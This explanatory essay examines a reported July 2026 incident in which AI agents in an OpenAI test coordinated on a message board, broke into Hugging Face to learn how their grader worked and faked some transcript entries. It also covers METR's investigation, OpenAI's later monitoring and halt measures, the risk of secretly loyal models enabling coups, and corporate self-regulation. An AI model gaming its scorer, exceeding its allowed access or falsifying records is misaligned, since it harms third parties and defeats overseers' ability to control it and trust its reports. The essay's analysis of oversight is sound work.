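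They traced messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also work out the agents' motives. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and wanted to trick the program that would score them. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They also believed the program would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version had no such check.

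The records lacked short stretches of activity in some transcripts, as well as some communication that took place on other services. Agents succeeded in faking entries on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts, and more sophisticated fakes might have escaped notice. There was far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents, whose judgement they found much worse than a human researcher's.

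The choice of evidence also matters. At first the investigators saw only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample would have been a poor basis for estimating how many agents took part or how many withdrew. After the investigators noted its limitations, OpenAI supplied a much broader set covering most of the agents that had used the board.

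OpenAI set the dates and agreed the seven questions that the investigation would cover. The questions excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread, and whether its planned repairs were adequate. The report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did during the main attack, but it offers little evidence about whether OpenAI managed them reasonably.

The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's warnings in May and June are likely to matter to that claim, which no court has yet upheld.

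### What OpenAI changed

After the incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold while OpenAI gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI also required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing.

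The most important change may be that staff are expected to pause an activity when they can't rule out a serious security breach. After the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Output also stops if the system itself fails.

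People are still much slower than the agents. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff may take another 30 minutes to respond, so an hour could pass before the agents stop. During the July incident, agents posted an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems, which would be faster but would make false alarms more disruptive.

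OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Its earlier safeguards had focused mainly on launch.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had already paused some work on Astra in August until it met stricter security requirements, which is evidence that the framework can delay development. But Astra was the first model to be rated Critical, so the prototype that drove the July attack had not been. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if the attack didn't cross the Critical line, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

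### When a few people control the agents

The July agents acted without instructions from anyone. Another danger is that powerful agents will do exactly what a few people at the company tell them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove a check on people who want to seize power. Such people have usually needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems could do that work instead. A developer's leaders could have access to the most powerful systems before anyone else. They might also train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and that model could pass the loyalty on when it helps to build its successor.

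Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that no small group should be able to direct powerful internal systems alone. A company could require people outside its leadership to approve the most consequential instructions, keep logs that executives can't edit, and apply the same restrictions to executives' own use of its models.

Anthropic recognises this danger and recommends that, once AI can automate research, the industry adopt controls on all employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO". But it doesn't list these controls among its own plans. Its plan to monitor insiders would provide some protection, as long as the people under suspicion can't decide who reads the logs.

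The argument is a warning about future systems and doesn't rest on a known case of a developer's leaders misusing AI in this way. Giving more people a say could slow down an emergency response, and each additional person with access to a model increases the risk that somebody steals it. The company can reduce the risk of theft by letting outsiders approve instructions without giving them access to the model.

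A second signature adds little if both signers answer to the same person, as with the shop's two approvers from finance. At least one approver would need to be someone the chief executive can't dismiss.

### Should companies approve their own research?

There is a serious case for letting developers set these rules. They know their own systems best, much of the relevant information is secret, and they can act quickly. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and security within weeks of the attack, while the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI by more than a year. Regulators who had written detailed requirements in 2024 might well have focused on public releases and overlooked a message board inside a test.

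An AI company has a conflict of interest because it profits from approving its own work. It sets the threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it, chooses the safeguards and can revise the policy. If it waits, it may lose customers and fall behind a competitor, while people outside the company bear much of the harm from a mistake. Even sincere managers can interpret uncertain evidence in the company's favour.

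The record partly supports both sides. OpenAI accepted expensive delays in August, but only after agents had broken into another company. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed policies, but it withdrew its firmest promise as it became harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold. Stronger evidence for self-regulation would be a company stopping profitable research because its model had crossed a research threshold, before any accident had happened.

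The law does not yet settle what companies must require before AI helps to build its successors. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under California and EU rules, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes breaking a commitment riskier, but developers choose most of the contents and can still make weak commitments.

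Leaders at both companies accept that voluntary restraint has limits. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes for a slowdown. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to make a safety case and whether that case is good enough. This would also address its concern about careless competitors.

Outside investigators can do useful work, as the METR report shows, but they need a right of access. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or review the findings. At present, a company can decline to invite them. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that concern about discouraging future invitations affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Investigators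 with a legal right to return would have less reason for that concern.
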